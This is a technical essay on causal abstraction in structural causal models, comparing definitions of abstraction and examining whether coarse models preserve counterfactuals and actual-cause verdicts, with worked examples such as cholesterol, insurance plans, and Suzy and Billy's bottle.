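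But the drug example contains such an intervention. Fixing a patient's wealth rules out no combination of treatment and recovery, so under Beckers and Halpern's definition it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. Suppose a patient from a poor background takes neither dose but would have taken both if wealthy. Making this patient wealthy changes "treated" from no to yes, whereas doing nothing leaves it at no. The example therefore isn't a strong abstraction in the original sense, so it isn't a constructive one. The original definition allows a coarse model to drop only variables that don't influence the ones it keeps.

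The invariance condition has the same problem if we read it literally, because two states that differ only in wealth have the same summary but lead to different doses. In their calculation, Xia and Bareinboim substitute the equation for wealth into the others before they build the coarse model, which makes wealth part of the background.

For counterfactuals, the looser version seems better. The coarse model has no variable for wealth, so nobody can use it to ask what would have happened if a patient had been wealthy, and it gives the right answer to every question it does allow. The stricter version would forbid many ordinary simplifications, but it prevents an action on a dropped variable from being treated as though nobody had acted.

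### Potential outcomes and other formulations

Many statisticians in medicine and the social sciences use Rubin causal models, which have no equations. A Rubin causal model is in effect a table with a row for each individual and a column for each potential outcome, such as whether that person would survive with the treatment. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, give a single definition of abstraction for models with and without equations. It compares counterfactual distributions, which are the joint probabilities of all the potential outcomes.

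They find that structural models obey rules that such a table can break. Under composition, if a variable has a certain value anyway, setting it to that value changes nothing else. Under reversibility, if setting Z to z makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes Z equal z, then Y must equal y even if nobody sets either. A table fits some structural model exactly when it extends to a complete table, with a column for every possible intervention, that obeys both rules.

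Ibeling and Icard suggest that failures of these rules come from leaving out relevant details, and they prove that every Rubin causal model is a constructive abstraction of one that fits a structural model. For example, suppose that a person has high LDL and low HDL and develops heart disease. A table of potential outcomes might include the result of setting total cholesterol to its actual level, but with HDL high instead of LDL. That result would probably be "no heart disease", even though the total is the same. The table can correctly summarize the fine model for that way of setting the total, but no set of equations in total cholesterol could produce it. Potential outcomes therefore allow some coarse models that structural equations don't, but in these models, setting a variable to the value it actually had can change the outcome.

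Lorenz and Tull restate the definitions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Their counterfactual abstraction is essentially Xia and Bareinboim's consistency on the counterfactual layer, but it starts from questions about the coarse model. A counterfactual question consists of several choices of which variables to set and which to observe, all in the same context. Each coarse question translates into a fine one by replacing every variable with its cluster. For any values of the fine clusters, summarising the values and then answering the coarse question must give the same probabilities as answering the fine question and then summarising the answer. Since every coarse question has exactly one fine counterpart, there is no need to decide separately which fine interventions to permit.

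Lorenz and Tull also use the name "constructive abstraction" for abstractions between causal models whose mechanisms are probabilities instead of equations. For these models, the definition compares only the results of interventions. Models A and B are the same model when written this way, as they are in the framework of causal kernels, so each is trivially a constructive abstraction of the other. Someone who reads that a model is a constructive abstraction should therefore check whether it has contexts.

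### Which actions count as interventions?

So far we have compared models only with other models. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) points out that something has to connect the interventions in a mathematical model to the actions people perform in the world.

They illustrate this with an imaginary dialogue about two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that A will keep its usual distribution if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but it also makes A equal 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again, and this time A keeps its usual distribution, so she declares her prediction correct.

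Sofia's reading is circular because she accepts an action as the right intervention only if it produces the result she predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this reading, every model that fits the observational data is also right about interventions, so no experiment could refute such a model. They also list four properties one might want from a way of reading actions as interventions, and prove that any reading with all four is circular. They work with models of probabilities but think their points apply equally to structural models.

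Summarising a system makes this problem harder to avoid, because a summary can wrongly predict the effects of an action even when the original model predicts them correctly. Suppose the fine model of the moving object is right about what happens when someone doubles its mass. The coarse model has only the two energies, so its user must decide how to describe that action in terms of them. If doubling the mass counts as doing nothing, the coarse model wrongly predicts that both energies stay the same. If it counts as raising the kinetic energy, the model wrongly predicts that the potential energy stays at 9.81 joules. If it counts as setting both energies to their new values, the prediction is right, but only because the user has supplied the answer, much as Sofia did.

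One reply is to restrict the permitted interventions, as Beckers and Halpern do. This works as long as people know which real actions are permitted, but someone who sees only the coarse model may be unable to tell. Jørgensen and colleagues offer five non-circular readings, and suggest that successful science often relies on such restrictions, left unstated but enforced by experimental protocols and background knowledge.

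This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem about context maps, which concerns only the relation between two models, but it does affect how the theorem can be used to answer questions about the object being modeled. "If the kinetic energy had been higher" is clear in the coarse model, but to ask about the object, we also have to specify whether it would have been heavier or faster.

### What each definition guarantees

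For the four definitions from uniform transformation to constructive abstraction, the last column assumes that the coarse distribution is the image of the fine one.

| Definition | What it requires | Same results of interventions? | Same joint counterfactuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Equal probabilities after each permitted intervention, for one pair of distributions | Yes, for permitted interventions | No |
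| Uniform transformation | The same for every fine distribution, or equivalently a match in every context | Yes, for permitted interventions | Yes, but ω may change the question |
| τ-abstraction | In addition, ω follows from τ, and every coarse state and context has a fine counterpart | Yes, for permitted interventions | Yes, but the permitted interventions may be few or trivial |
| Strong abstraction | In addition, the permitted list includes every coarse intervention and every fine one with a coarse counterpart | Yes, for all coarse interventions | Yes, for all coarse interventions |
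| Constructive abstraction (for models with contexts) | In addition, each coarse variable has its own cluster | Yes, for all coarse interventions | Yes, for all coarse interventions |
| Consistency on the interventional layer | Equal probabilities for every question about doing | Yes, for all coarse interventions | No |
| Consistency on the counterfactual layer | Equal probabilities for every question about imagining | Yes, for all coarse interventions | Yes, but interventions on dropped variables go untested |
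| Counterfactual abstraction | The same, starting from the coarse model's questions | Yes, for all coarse interventions | Yes, but interventions on dropped variables go untested |

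## What is the counterfactual when a coarse event could have happened in several ways?

Suppose a patient falls ill whenever LDL is 130 or more. The patient has an HDL level of 50 and an LDL level of 150, so total cholesterol is 200 and the patient is ill. Whether the patient would have been healthy with a total of 170 depends on which level was lower. The patient would have been healthy if LDL had been 30 points lower, at 120, but still ill if HDL had been 30 points lower, because LDL would still have been 150.

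The numbers are invented, but total cholesterol is the standard example of this difficulty. Spirtes and Scheines analysed such "ambiguous manipulations" in 2004. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) cites their work as showing that these manipulations cause serious problems when nobody knows how they will be carried out.

If both ways of lowering the total are permitted interventions, no context-by-context match exists. Let u be the patient's context, let a be the intervention that sets HDL to 50 and LDL to 120, and let b be the one that sets HDL to 20 and LDL to 150. Both correspond to the same coarse intervention, "set the total to 170". A match would require

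illness in M_coarse(τ_U(u), total = 170) = illness in M_fine(u, a) = no,

illness in M_coarse(τ_U(u), total = 170) = illness in M_fine(u, b) = yes.

The left-hand sides are identical, so they can't have different values. Another context map wouldn't help, because the same coarse context appears in both lines. More detail about the patient wouldn't help either, because a and b are different actions on the same patient.

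### Three responses and what they cost

The strictest response is to forbid coarse variables like total cholesterol, as the abstract invariance condition does. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* points out that this condition is hard to check in practice, and that any compression of data violates it if the lost information affects something later. The condition would also exclude many ordinary terms, such as the average temperature of a room, which can be 70°F because the whole room is comfortable or because one corner is superheated and the rest is frozen.

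A milder version keeps the variable but permits only some of the fine interventions, such as those that lower LDL. "Had total cholesterol been 170" then has one answer, but that answer describes the effect of lowering LDL.

Another response is to give each way of realising the coarse event a probability, which Beckers and colleagues call an intervention distribution. If we know that a heater's fan circulates the air, for example, we can give most of the probability to fairly even temperatures. If 80 percent of falls in total cholesterol came about through LDL and the rest through HDL, our patient would have been healthy with probability 0.8. These probabilities have to come from outside the coarse model, and the ones for cholesterol change if doctors switch to another drug.

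One can also accept that the counterfactual has only a probability, and that no further fact settles whether it is true. The drawback is that "this patient would have been healthy" may then be neither true nor false.

### Disjunctive actions

Setting the total to 170 means doing one of many specific things without saying which. Pearl examined such disjunctive actions in a 2017 paper on "physical and metaphysical counterfactuals". An ordinary structural model defines the results of setting X to 1 and of setting X to 2, but not of setting X to 1 or 2. Pearl used a method from philosophical logic called imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to worlds where the disjunction is true. He showed that every rule for moving it corresponds to a policy under which an agent picks one of the specific actions with given probabilities.

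This replaces an obscure question about nearby worlds with a practical one about what the agent would do, but the structural model doesn't determine the policy. Beckers (2025) reports in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that Pearl concluded any method that gives exact probabilities must rely on ad hoc, metaphysical assumptions. Pearl also warned against taking such extensions literally without guidance from the decision at hand. For our patient, a probability of 0.8 is useful to a doctor choosing a drug only if the drug lowers LDL in about 80% of cases.

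Xia and Bareinboim discuss several rules in an appendix to *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. One could always use the same realisation, which is arbitrary. One could also count people as ill only if they would be ill under every realisation, or if they would be ill under at least one. For our patient, the last two rules give probabilities of illness of 0 and 1 respectively.

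They find it more appealing to keep the realisation the person would have had anyway. For someone who already has a cheap insurance plan, "had the plan been cheap" would then mean that same plan. But this gives no answer for people whose actual plan is expensive, or for our patient, whose actual total isn't 170. It also makes the outcome depend on the unobserved factors that led to the person's own plan, so the coarse probabilities are harder to estimate from data. They therefore draw the realisation at random.

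### Projected abstractions

The main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Plans 1 and 3 lead to approval of 90 percent of claims, but plan 2 to only 10 percent. The first company puts 80 percent of its cheap-plan customers on plan 1 and 20 percent on plan 2. The second company does the reverse.

A data scientist wants a coarse model that records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. This violates the invariance condition, since the two cheap plans have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim build what they call a projected abstraction:

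1. Split the plan into a part that the coarse model keeps (cheap or expensive) and a part that it drops (which cheap plan).
2. Make the dropped part a background variable, with the probabilities that each plan has among cheap plans from the same company.
3. To compute whether a claim succeeds, put the two parts back together and use the fine model's equation.

If customers of the first company all had cheap plans, the approval rate would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 percent. At the second company it would be 26 percent. The company affects approval only through the plan in the fine model, but the coarse causal graph also needs an arrow directly from company to approval, because the company helps predict which cheap plan a customer gets.

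Xia and Bareinboim tested this with coloured images of handwritten digits, using a coarse variable that recorded only whether an image was light or dark. As the amount of data grew, the error of a neural model with the extra arrow kept shrinking, but a model without the arrow still failed to learn the right answer.

They prove that their construction matches the fine model on every coarse counterfactual question, as long as each coarse intervention means a random draw of this kind. This guarantee is much weaker than a context-by-context match, because it covers probabilities over people and random draws, not what would have happened to a particular customer. It also assumes that the different ways a coarse event can happen would occur in their usual proportions. If a regulator required the first company to sell only cheap plans and the company responded by selling everyone plan 2, the approval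 rate would be 10 percent instead of 74.

The theorem also seems to go too far when a question involves the actual outcome. Consider customers of the first company who already have a cheap plan, and ask how many had a claim approved that would have failed "had the plan been cheap". In any structural model the answer is none, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. But if we draw the plan again in the fine model, some of these customers switch plans. The probability of going from plan 1 to plan 2 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse is the same. Approval under one plan is independent of approval under the other in this example, so the share is

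0.16 × (0.9 × 0.9) + 0.16 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1312.

About 13 percent of these customers would lose an approval if they were given what they already had, and no structural coarse model can reproduce that number. Keeping each customer's own plan would avoid the problem here but bring back the difficulties that led Xia and Bareinboim to reject that rule.

### Chance in the coarse model only

So far, the coarse probabilities have summarised a deterministic fine model. Beckers argues that a coarse model can involve chance that no additional variable would remove, even if the world is deterministic at the finest level.

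He allows only realistic variables, which stand for real properties, and requires every combination of their values to make sense. He also assumes a fundamental level of description, where no value of a variable can be divided into several distinct real properties.

In one of his examples, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and two other variables, Y and A, copy X. The coarse model replaces X with Z, which is 0 if X is at most 40 and 1 otherwise. If Z is 0, Y is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 40, so knowing Z leaves Y uncertain.

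Adding a background variable W, so that Z and W together determine Y, would fix the problem but contradict the assumption that X is fundamental. When Z is 1, Y can take 60 values, so W needs at least 60 values. Each of these must also be compatible with Z = 0, which gives at least 60 distinct real states with Z = 0. X has only 40 values there, so at least one of them would have to be divisible into several real states.

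Whether the coarse model can be deterministic depends on where the split is. If it were at 50, W could be the position of X within its half, from 1 to 50, and Z and W would determine Y exactly.

One might instead keep X as a background variable and compute both Z and Y from it. That model is deterministic, but changing Z while X stays fixed has no effect on Y, so Z is no longer a cause of Y. The model also violates Beckers's rule about combinations, since X can't be 10 while Z is 1.

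Others would say that Z is just a badly chosen variable. Beckers replies that this doesn't help without an independent criterion for a good choice. Someone could also deny that any fundamental level exists. Beckers doubts that there is a persuasive argument for this and thinks a theory of counterfactuals shouldn't depend on one.

### Counterfactuals without determinism

Beckers then proposes a way to evaluate counterfactuals in models that involve chance. It applies to causally complete models, where the background variables include every further cause that carries relevant information. The models must also satisfy the Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, we learn nothing more about it from other variables that it doesn't affect. The example with both Y and A fails this condition, so Beckers's method doesn't cover it. Given only that Z is 0, the probability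 that Y differs from 10 is 39/40, but it drops to 0 if we also learn that A is 10.

For models it does cover, a counterfactual about one intervention works like this:

1. Start with the actual values of all variables.
2. Make the imagined change.
3. Go through the later variables in causal order. Keep a variable's actual value if its direct causes have the same values as before. Otherwise, draw a new value from its probabilities given the new values of its causes.

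Suppose that treatment is the only cause of survival in the model, and that a patient survives with probability p0 without it and p1 with it. A treated patient has died. Without the treatment, this patient would have survived with probability p0, the same as anyone else, because the death carries no information about the outcome that didn't occur. The share of people whom the treatment harms is therefore

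P(survives without treatment, dies with it) = p0 × (1 − p1).

Pearl's approach allows any share within Tian and Pearl's bounds, whereas Beckers's method gives a single value. In the coin example, that value is 1/4, halfway between 0 in model A and 1/2 in model B.

However, the method wouldn't apply if the coin were a real gene, since a complete model would then have to include it. In the earlier drug example, if we leave out patients' resistance and use only the survival rates of 40 percent without the drug and 25 percent with it, the formula gives 30 percent as the share of the population that the drug would kill. If we include resistance, the formula gives 0 for resistant patients, who all survive on the drug, and 30 percent for the other three quarters of the population, for a correct total of 22.5 percent.

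Galhotra and Halpern reached the same probabilities in 2024 by assuming that an equation's results for different values of a variable's causes are independent of one another. Beckers proves that the two proposals agree on all counterfactuals. His earlier method agrees with them on questions about a single intervention and on the usual probabilities that a cause was necessary or sufficient, but not on every joint question. The statistician Philip Dawid, who opposes using counterfactuals in decisions, had also suggested this kind of independence. The agreement gives the proposals less support than it may seem to, because they all rely on the same assumption, which no experiment can test.

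### Why not use the fine model's answer?

If a deterministic fine model exists, it may seem better to derive every coarse counterfactual from it. Beckers considers this worth pursuing but gives three reasons for not doing so himself.

One problem is that this approach requires a deterministic causal model at the fine level, and there is little evidence that one always exists. Some philosophers hold that causation appears only at larger scales, in which case even deterministic physics would not provide such a model.

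He also thinks many coarse concepts have no abstraction map, because nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as a civil war, inflation or gratitude. In other cases a map exists but people deliberately ignore the details. For example, a large language model's choice of words depends on a deterministic pseudo-random number generator, but users normally treat the choice as random.

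His remaining reason is the problem of disjunctive actions. To translate a coarse counterfactual, we would need to know how likely each fine realisation is both when the coarse event happens by itself and when someone brings it about, since these probabilities can differ. For example, low total cholesterol might usually reflect low LDL in people who take no medicine, while a particular drug might lower the total by lowering HDL.

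The lack of an abstraction map is the most serious of these problems for anyone who wants to preserve human values in a new model, because people care about many things as vague as gratitude. Without a map, the coarse counterfactual has no fine counterfactual to match. But when a detailed model and a map are both available, as with cholesterol, ignoring them would discard information a doctor needs.

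### When the match is only approximate

Most scientific models match finer ones only roughly. Beckers and colleagues use the example of El Niño, which other researchers had modelled by reducing maps of wind and sea temperature to two coarse variables. Their model predicted the effects of changes in the wind well, but not perfectly.

To measure such errors, one first chooses a distance between coarse states. Users can give more weight to the variables they care about. For each context and permitted intervention, one then calculates the distance between the results of the two routes, using the context map that makes the overall error smallest. Beckers and colleagues define several ways to combine these distances:

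- the largest distance in any context, for any intervention
- the average distance over contexts, for the worst intervention
- the share of contexts where the distance exceeds some threshold, for the worst intervention
- the average over both contexts and fine realisations, for the worst coarse intervention

Small errors in a fine model can become large ones in a coarse model. If a model of our patient predicts an LDL of 129 when the true value is 130, it is off by less than one percent, but a coarse variable that counts 129 as healthy and 130 as ill will be wrong.

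A small error in enough contexts does limit how wrong a counterfactual can be. Suppose that the two routes disagree about survival in at most a share ε of contexts if everybody gets a treatment, and in at most a share ε if nobody does. Let D₁ and D₀ be these two sets of contexts, and let the coarse distribution be the image of the fine one under the context map. In any context outside both sets, the models agree on what happens with and without the treatment, so they also agree on whether it would kill that patient. Therefore

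|share harmed in the coarse model − share harmed in the fine model| ≤ P(D₀ or D₁) ≤ P(D₀) + P(D₁) ≤ 2ε.

The error can be this large. Suppose the treatment harms nobody in the fine model. In a share ε of contexts, the patient dies either way, but the coarse model wrongly predicts survival without the treatment. In another share ε, the patient survives either way, but the coarse model wrongly predicts death with the treatment. Each intervention has an error of only ε, but in the coarse model the treatment harms the patient in a share 2ε of contexts.

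Nothing like this holds if we compare only the distributions after each intervention. Models A and B from the coin example have no error by that measure, but they differ by 1/2 on the share harmed. Comparing the models context by context does reveal an error. The treatment changes nobody's outcome in model A and everybody's in model B, so however we pair their contexts, the models disagree in each pair on exactly one of the two outcomes, with or without treatment. The shares of pairs that disagree under each intervention therefore add up to 1, so at least one share is 1/2 or more.

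A and B are also a counterexample to a proposition in the paper by Beckers and colleagues, according to which the average distance between two probabilistic models is zero exactly when their distributions match after every intervention. A zero distance does guarantee matching distributions, but A and B have matching distributions after every intervention and a distance above zero.

The 2ε bound is most useful when harm is common. If the error is 1 percent for each intervention, the estimated share harmed is off by at most 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a treatment that kills 20 percent of patients from one that kills none, but not to detect a treatment that kills 0.1 percent.

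## If all the counterfactuals match, do the verdicts about causes match?

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with a claim about an actual cause, that David got cancer last year because he had smoked heavily for 30 years. The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test, which courts use. An event passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis based his theory of causation on much the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, he took one event to depend causally on another if the first would occur if the second did, and would not occur if the second did not.

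A coarse model that matches the fine one in each context preserves verdicts that rest on the but-for test. Other verdicts about actual causes can change even if every counterfactual matches.

### But-for causes carry over

Suppose a coarse model matches a fine one in every context, and the permitted interventions include doing nothing. Take a fine context u, and suppose that X = x and Y = y both happen in the corresponding coarse context. Then X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y if setting X to some other value x′ would make Y differ from y. Let i be any permitted fine intervention whose coarse counterpart is "set X to x′". The match implies that

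value of Y in M_coarse(τ_U(u), X = x′) = value of Y in τ(M_fine(u, i)).

The outcome therefore fails in the coarse model exactly when it fails in the fine one. What actually happened is also the same in both, so X = x is a but-for cause in both models or in neither. The choice of fine intervention doesn't matter, because all fine interventions with the same coarse counterpart lead to the same coarse outcome.

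In one context of the election example, there are 52 votes in favour if the first advertisement runs and 48 if it doesn't. Both models count the advertisement as a but-for cause of the win in that context. If the coarse distribution is the image of the fine one, the models also agree on how often this happens.

The result covers only causes and outcomes that the coarse model can represent. Suppose the first bloc cast 21 of the 52 votes in favour. Those 21 votes are a but-for cause of the win in both models, because if the bloc had cast 18 instead, the total would have been 49, too few to win. No single vote is a but-for cause, because switching one would have left 51, which is still enough. The coarse model can't represent that second verdict, because only the fine model has variables for single votes.

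Beckers and Halpern left it to future work whether the notion of an actual cause could apply across models.

### Halpern's modified definition

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the outcome anyway, as when Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. In the usual version of this example, both throw accurately, and Suzy's rock shatters the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Most people still say that she broke the bottle and he didn't.

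Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causes in 2001 to handle such cases and updated it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happen.
2. There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, and an alternative setting x′, such that the outcome fails if one sets X to x′ and holds every variable in W at its actual value.
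3. X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The set W is called the witness. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. If a cause consists of several events, each is called part of a cause.

In the election, any three of the 52 votes in favour are together a cause of the win, so each vote is part of a cause. The first bloc's 33 votes together are not a cause, because the definition requires minimality and smaller groups of those votes would do. The bloc's total is a cause in the coarse model, so even here a coarse cause corresponds to a fine event that contains causes but is not one itself.

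The earlier versions also allowed the other variables to take values they didn't actually have. One could ask what would have happened if Billy hadn't thrown, so the definitions needed a further condition to stop his throw from counting as a cause too. Halpern's modified definition is simpler because it allows only actual values. He says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition, including his own, is the right one.

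### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The fine model has five variables, each 0 or 1. The context determines whether Suzy throws (ST) and whether Billy throws (BT). The others record whether Suzy's rock hits (SH), whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle (BH) and whether the bottle shatters (BS):

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we set ST to 0 and hold BH at its actual value of 0. Then SH is also 0 and the bottle doesn't shatter, so her throw is a cause, with BH as the witness. Holding BH fixed blocks Billy's route to the bottle and leaves only the route through Suzy's rock. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which uses the same model, describes this more generally as a way to study causation along one path.

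Billy's throw is not a cause by itself. If we set BT to 0, Suzy still throws, so SH is 1 whether or not we hold it fixed, and the bottle shatters under every choice of witness. His throw isn't part of a larger cause either. Any set of changes that prevents the shattering must change ST or SH, and each of those is already a cause by itself, so adding Billy's throw violates minimality.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) reaches the same verdicts, counting Suzy's throw and her hit as causes and Billy's throw as neither a cause nor part of one. The verdict on Suzy doesn't depend much on the choice of definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) reports that all the definitions it compares give this verdict.

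### Dropping the hits

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that if each coarse variable has its own cluster of fine variables, we can get from the fine variables to the coarse ones in three steps. We drop some variables, merge each cluster into one variable, and then merge some of the values. Each step affects verdicts about causes differently.

Suppose we drop SH and BH. Substituting their equations into the one for BS gives

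BS = ST or (BT and not ST) = ST or BT.

The coarse model has this one equation, and the context still determines who throws. It agrees with the fine model in every context for every intervention on ST, BT and BS, so all counterfactuals about these three variables match.

But the verdict changes. If we set ST to 0, the bottle shatters whether or not we hold BT at 1, so Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. The same goes for Billy's. Setting both to 0 keeps the bottle intact, so the two throws together are one cause, and each is an equal part of it. In the fine model, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself and Billy's is not part of any cause. The older definitions do no better. Halpern (2014) finds in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that the 2005 version counts each throw as a cause in the coarse model.

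A cleverer definition can't fix this, because several different fine models have the same coarse model. In all of the following, BS = SH or BH:

| Fine model | Equations for the hits | Verdict if both throw |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock arrives first | SH = ST; BH = BT and not SH | Suzy's throw alone is a cause |
| Billy's rock arrives first | BH = BT; SH = ST and not BH | Billy's throw alone is a cause |
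| The rocks arrive together | SH = ST; BH = BT | The two throws together are one cause |

Dropping the hit variables leaves BS = ST or BT in all three cases, with the same contexts. Any rule that takes only the coarse model and the coarse context as input must give the same answer in all three. The right answers differ, so the rule can be correct in at most one case. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) raises the same objection to this coarse model, which cannot distinguish the rocks arriving together from Suzy's rock arriving first.

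If the context determines whose rock is faster, as Halpern suggests, one fine model is enough to produce the problem, because two contexts in which both people throw can have opposite verdicts. We could keep the order of arrival as a background variable in the coarse model, but none of the model's equations would use it, so it couldn't affect a test that consists of changing variables and solving the equations.

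The same problem arises outside races between rocks. Halpern discusses an example from Brad Weslake in which a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches share a position. With A at 1 and the others at −1, A seems irrelevant. But the lamp could also work by checking whether some position is empty. This gives the same equation, since three switches leave a position empty exactly when at least two of them share a position. Now A seems to matter, because position 0 is empty partly because A is at 1. If we add a variable for whether each position is empty, A = 1 becomes a cause under the modified definition, because the lamp goes off if we move A to 0 while holding "position 1 is empty" at its actual value of no.

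Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, concludes from an example much like the rocks that two models can agree on every formula about their shared variables without being equivalent. He also requires them to agree on which events guarantee which others, step by step, whatever values the remaining variables take. In the fine model, Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, which guarantees that the bottle shatters. Billy's throw gives no such guarantee, because whether his rock hits depends on hers. In the coarse model, either throw guarantees the shattering, so the models aren't equivalent by his standard.

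Strong abstraction would also rule out this coarse model. It is a τ-abstraction if we allow interventions only on ST, BT and BS. But fixing BH at 0 leaves every combination of values for those three variables possible, so its coarse counterpart is to do nothing. Setting both ST and BH to 0 in the fine model therefore corresponds to setting only ST to 0 in the coarse one. The bottle then survives in the fine model but shatters in the coarse one. This intervention on ST and BH is the one that showed Suzy's throw to be a cause, and the two models' counterfactuals match only if we forbid it.

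### Merging the hits

It may therefore seem that a stricter definition of abstraction would protect the verdict. Suppose we keep both hits but store them in a single variable, H = (SH, BH), which has four possible values. The equations become

- H = (1, 0) if Suzy throws, (0, 1) if only Billy throws, and (0, 0) if neither does
- BS = 0 if H = (0, 0), and 1 otherwise

No information is lost, since every fine state corresponds to exactly one coarse state. The two hits form one cluster, and ST, BT and BS each form their own. Every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart, and setting H means setting both hits. Fixing BH alone has no coarse counterpart, because it rules out some values of H without determining which of the others occurs. The models match in every context for all interventions that have counterparts. The coarse model is therefore a constructive abstraction of the fine one, which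 is the strictest kind of abstraction.

Now test Suzy's throw again. The actual value of H is (1, 0).

- If we set ST to 0 and hold nothing fixed, H becomes (0, 1) and the bottle shatters.
- If we also hold BT at 1, the result is the same.
- If we hold H at (1, 0), the bottle shatters because H still records a hit by Suzy's rock.

The test in the fine model held BH at 0 while letting SH change. That isn't possible here because H combines the two variables, so Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself. Billy's throw isn't one either, since setting BT to 0 leaves H at (1, 0). Setting both throws to 0 saves the bottle, and the two throws are again equal parts of one cause.

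Unlike the model without the hits, this one still shows whose rock hit the bottle to anyone who knows what (1, 0) stands for. The modified definition doesn't use that information, since it can only hold a variable's whole value fixed or let it change.

One could recover the verdict by counting an event as a cause whenever a chain of but-for causes links it to the effect. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of H = (1, 0), which is a but-for cause of the shattering, while Billy's throw makes no difference to H. Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, recalls using such chains for easier cases of this kind. But this rule also counts some events as causes that don't seem to be. Suppose an engineer flips a switch, so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin and the train arrives as it would have anyway. The flip is a but-for cause of the train's being on the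 right-hand track, which is a but-for cause of its arrival if the alternative is to take neither track. The rule therefore counts the flip as a cause of the arrival.

The train example also shows that merging variables can improve a verdict. With separate variables for "went left" and "went right", the flip is a cause of the arrival under the modified definition, because if we hold "went left" at no and undo the flip, the train takes neither track and doesn't arrive. If we merge the two into one variable for the track, the flip is no longer a cause. Halpern instead keeps the separate variables and appeals to normality, since a train that doesn't go left when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what actually happened.

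But the same merger can remove a cause that seems genuine. Bennett (1987) imagines, in *Event-causation*, a massage that dislodges a blood clot. The clot would have killed the patient within ten minutes, but the massage starts another chain of events that kills the patient two hours later. Let the outcome be that the patient is dead by the evening. The equations have the same form as in the train example, since the massage closes one route to the outcome and opens another, but Bennett counts the massage as a cause. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* acknowledges that people can judge examples with the same causal structure differently, and doesn't treat the definition of actual causes as settled. A coarse model can preserve a fine model's verdict under a stated definition, but that verdict may be questionable.

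### Coarser values

If H records only whether any rock hit, it no longer records whose rock it was, so the argument that no rule can recover the verdict applies again. The resulting model isn't a strong abstraction, because keeping Suzy's rock from hitting now corresponds to doing nothing, even though it saves the bottle when only she throws.

Making the values of a cause coarser usually changes the verdicts less. *Causal Abstraction* repeats an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird that pecks at anything red. The bird sees a crimson target and pecks. Crimson is a but-for cause of the peck, since the bird wouldn't have pecked at a blue target. In a coarser model that distinguishes only red from other colours, red is a but-for cause for the same reason. Someone might even prefer the coarser model, because naming crimson as the cause wrongly suggests that the bird would have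 ignored scarlet.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* makes such contrasts explicit with a form of the modified definition in which one event rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. For example, the color being crimson rather than blue caused the bird to peck rather than not peck, but its being crimson rather than scarlet did not.

### Coarser outcomes

When a model's outcome variable is made coarser, it can be hard to tell whether the verdict about causes has changed or whether it is only about a different effect. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters the bottle after 1.0 seconds, and Billy's would have done so after 1.1. In a model whose only variables are the two throws and the time of shattering, Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the bottle's shattering at 1.0 seconds. If we replace the time with a variable for whether the bottle shattered at all, her throw and Billy's become equal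 parts of one cause.

To compare the two models on the same outcome, we can translate the coarse outcome back into the fine model, where it means "the bottle shattered at some time". The modified definition allows such either-or outcomes. In the model with times, the throws are also equal parts of one cause of this outcome, so the verdicts match. Why the bottle shattered at 1.0 seconds is a different question. When we dropped or merged the hits, by contrast, the verdicts differed even though the outcome was BS = 1 in both models.

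Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, mention another way to refine the outcome, by letting BS distinguish shattering by Suzy's rock from shattering by Billy's. Her throw is then a but-for cause of shattering by her rock rather than by his, but still not of shattering rather than not shattering, which was the original question.

Some philosophers would say that we meant the finer outcome all along. On this view events are fragile, which means that a slightly different shattering would have been a different event. Lewis thinks this is sometimes right. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but he would have died a different death. Lewis finds this less natural for the bottle, since people usually say that the same event could have happened slightly later. He thinks there is no determinate answer to how much later, because nobody has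 decided.

The values we choose for a coarse variable can change which events count as but-for causes. Suzy's throw is a but-for cause of the recorded time of shattering if we record it to the nearest tenth of a second, but not if we round to whole seconds, because the times with and without her throw both round to 1.

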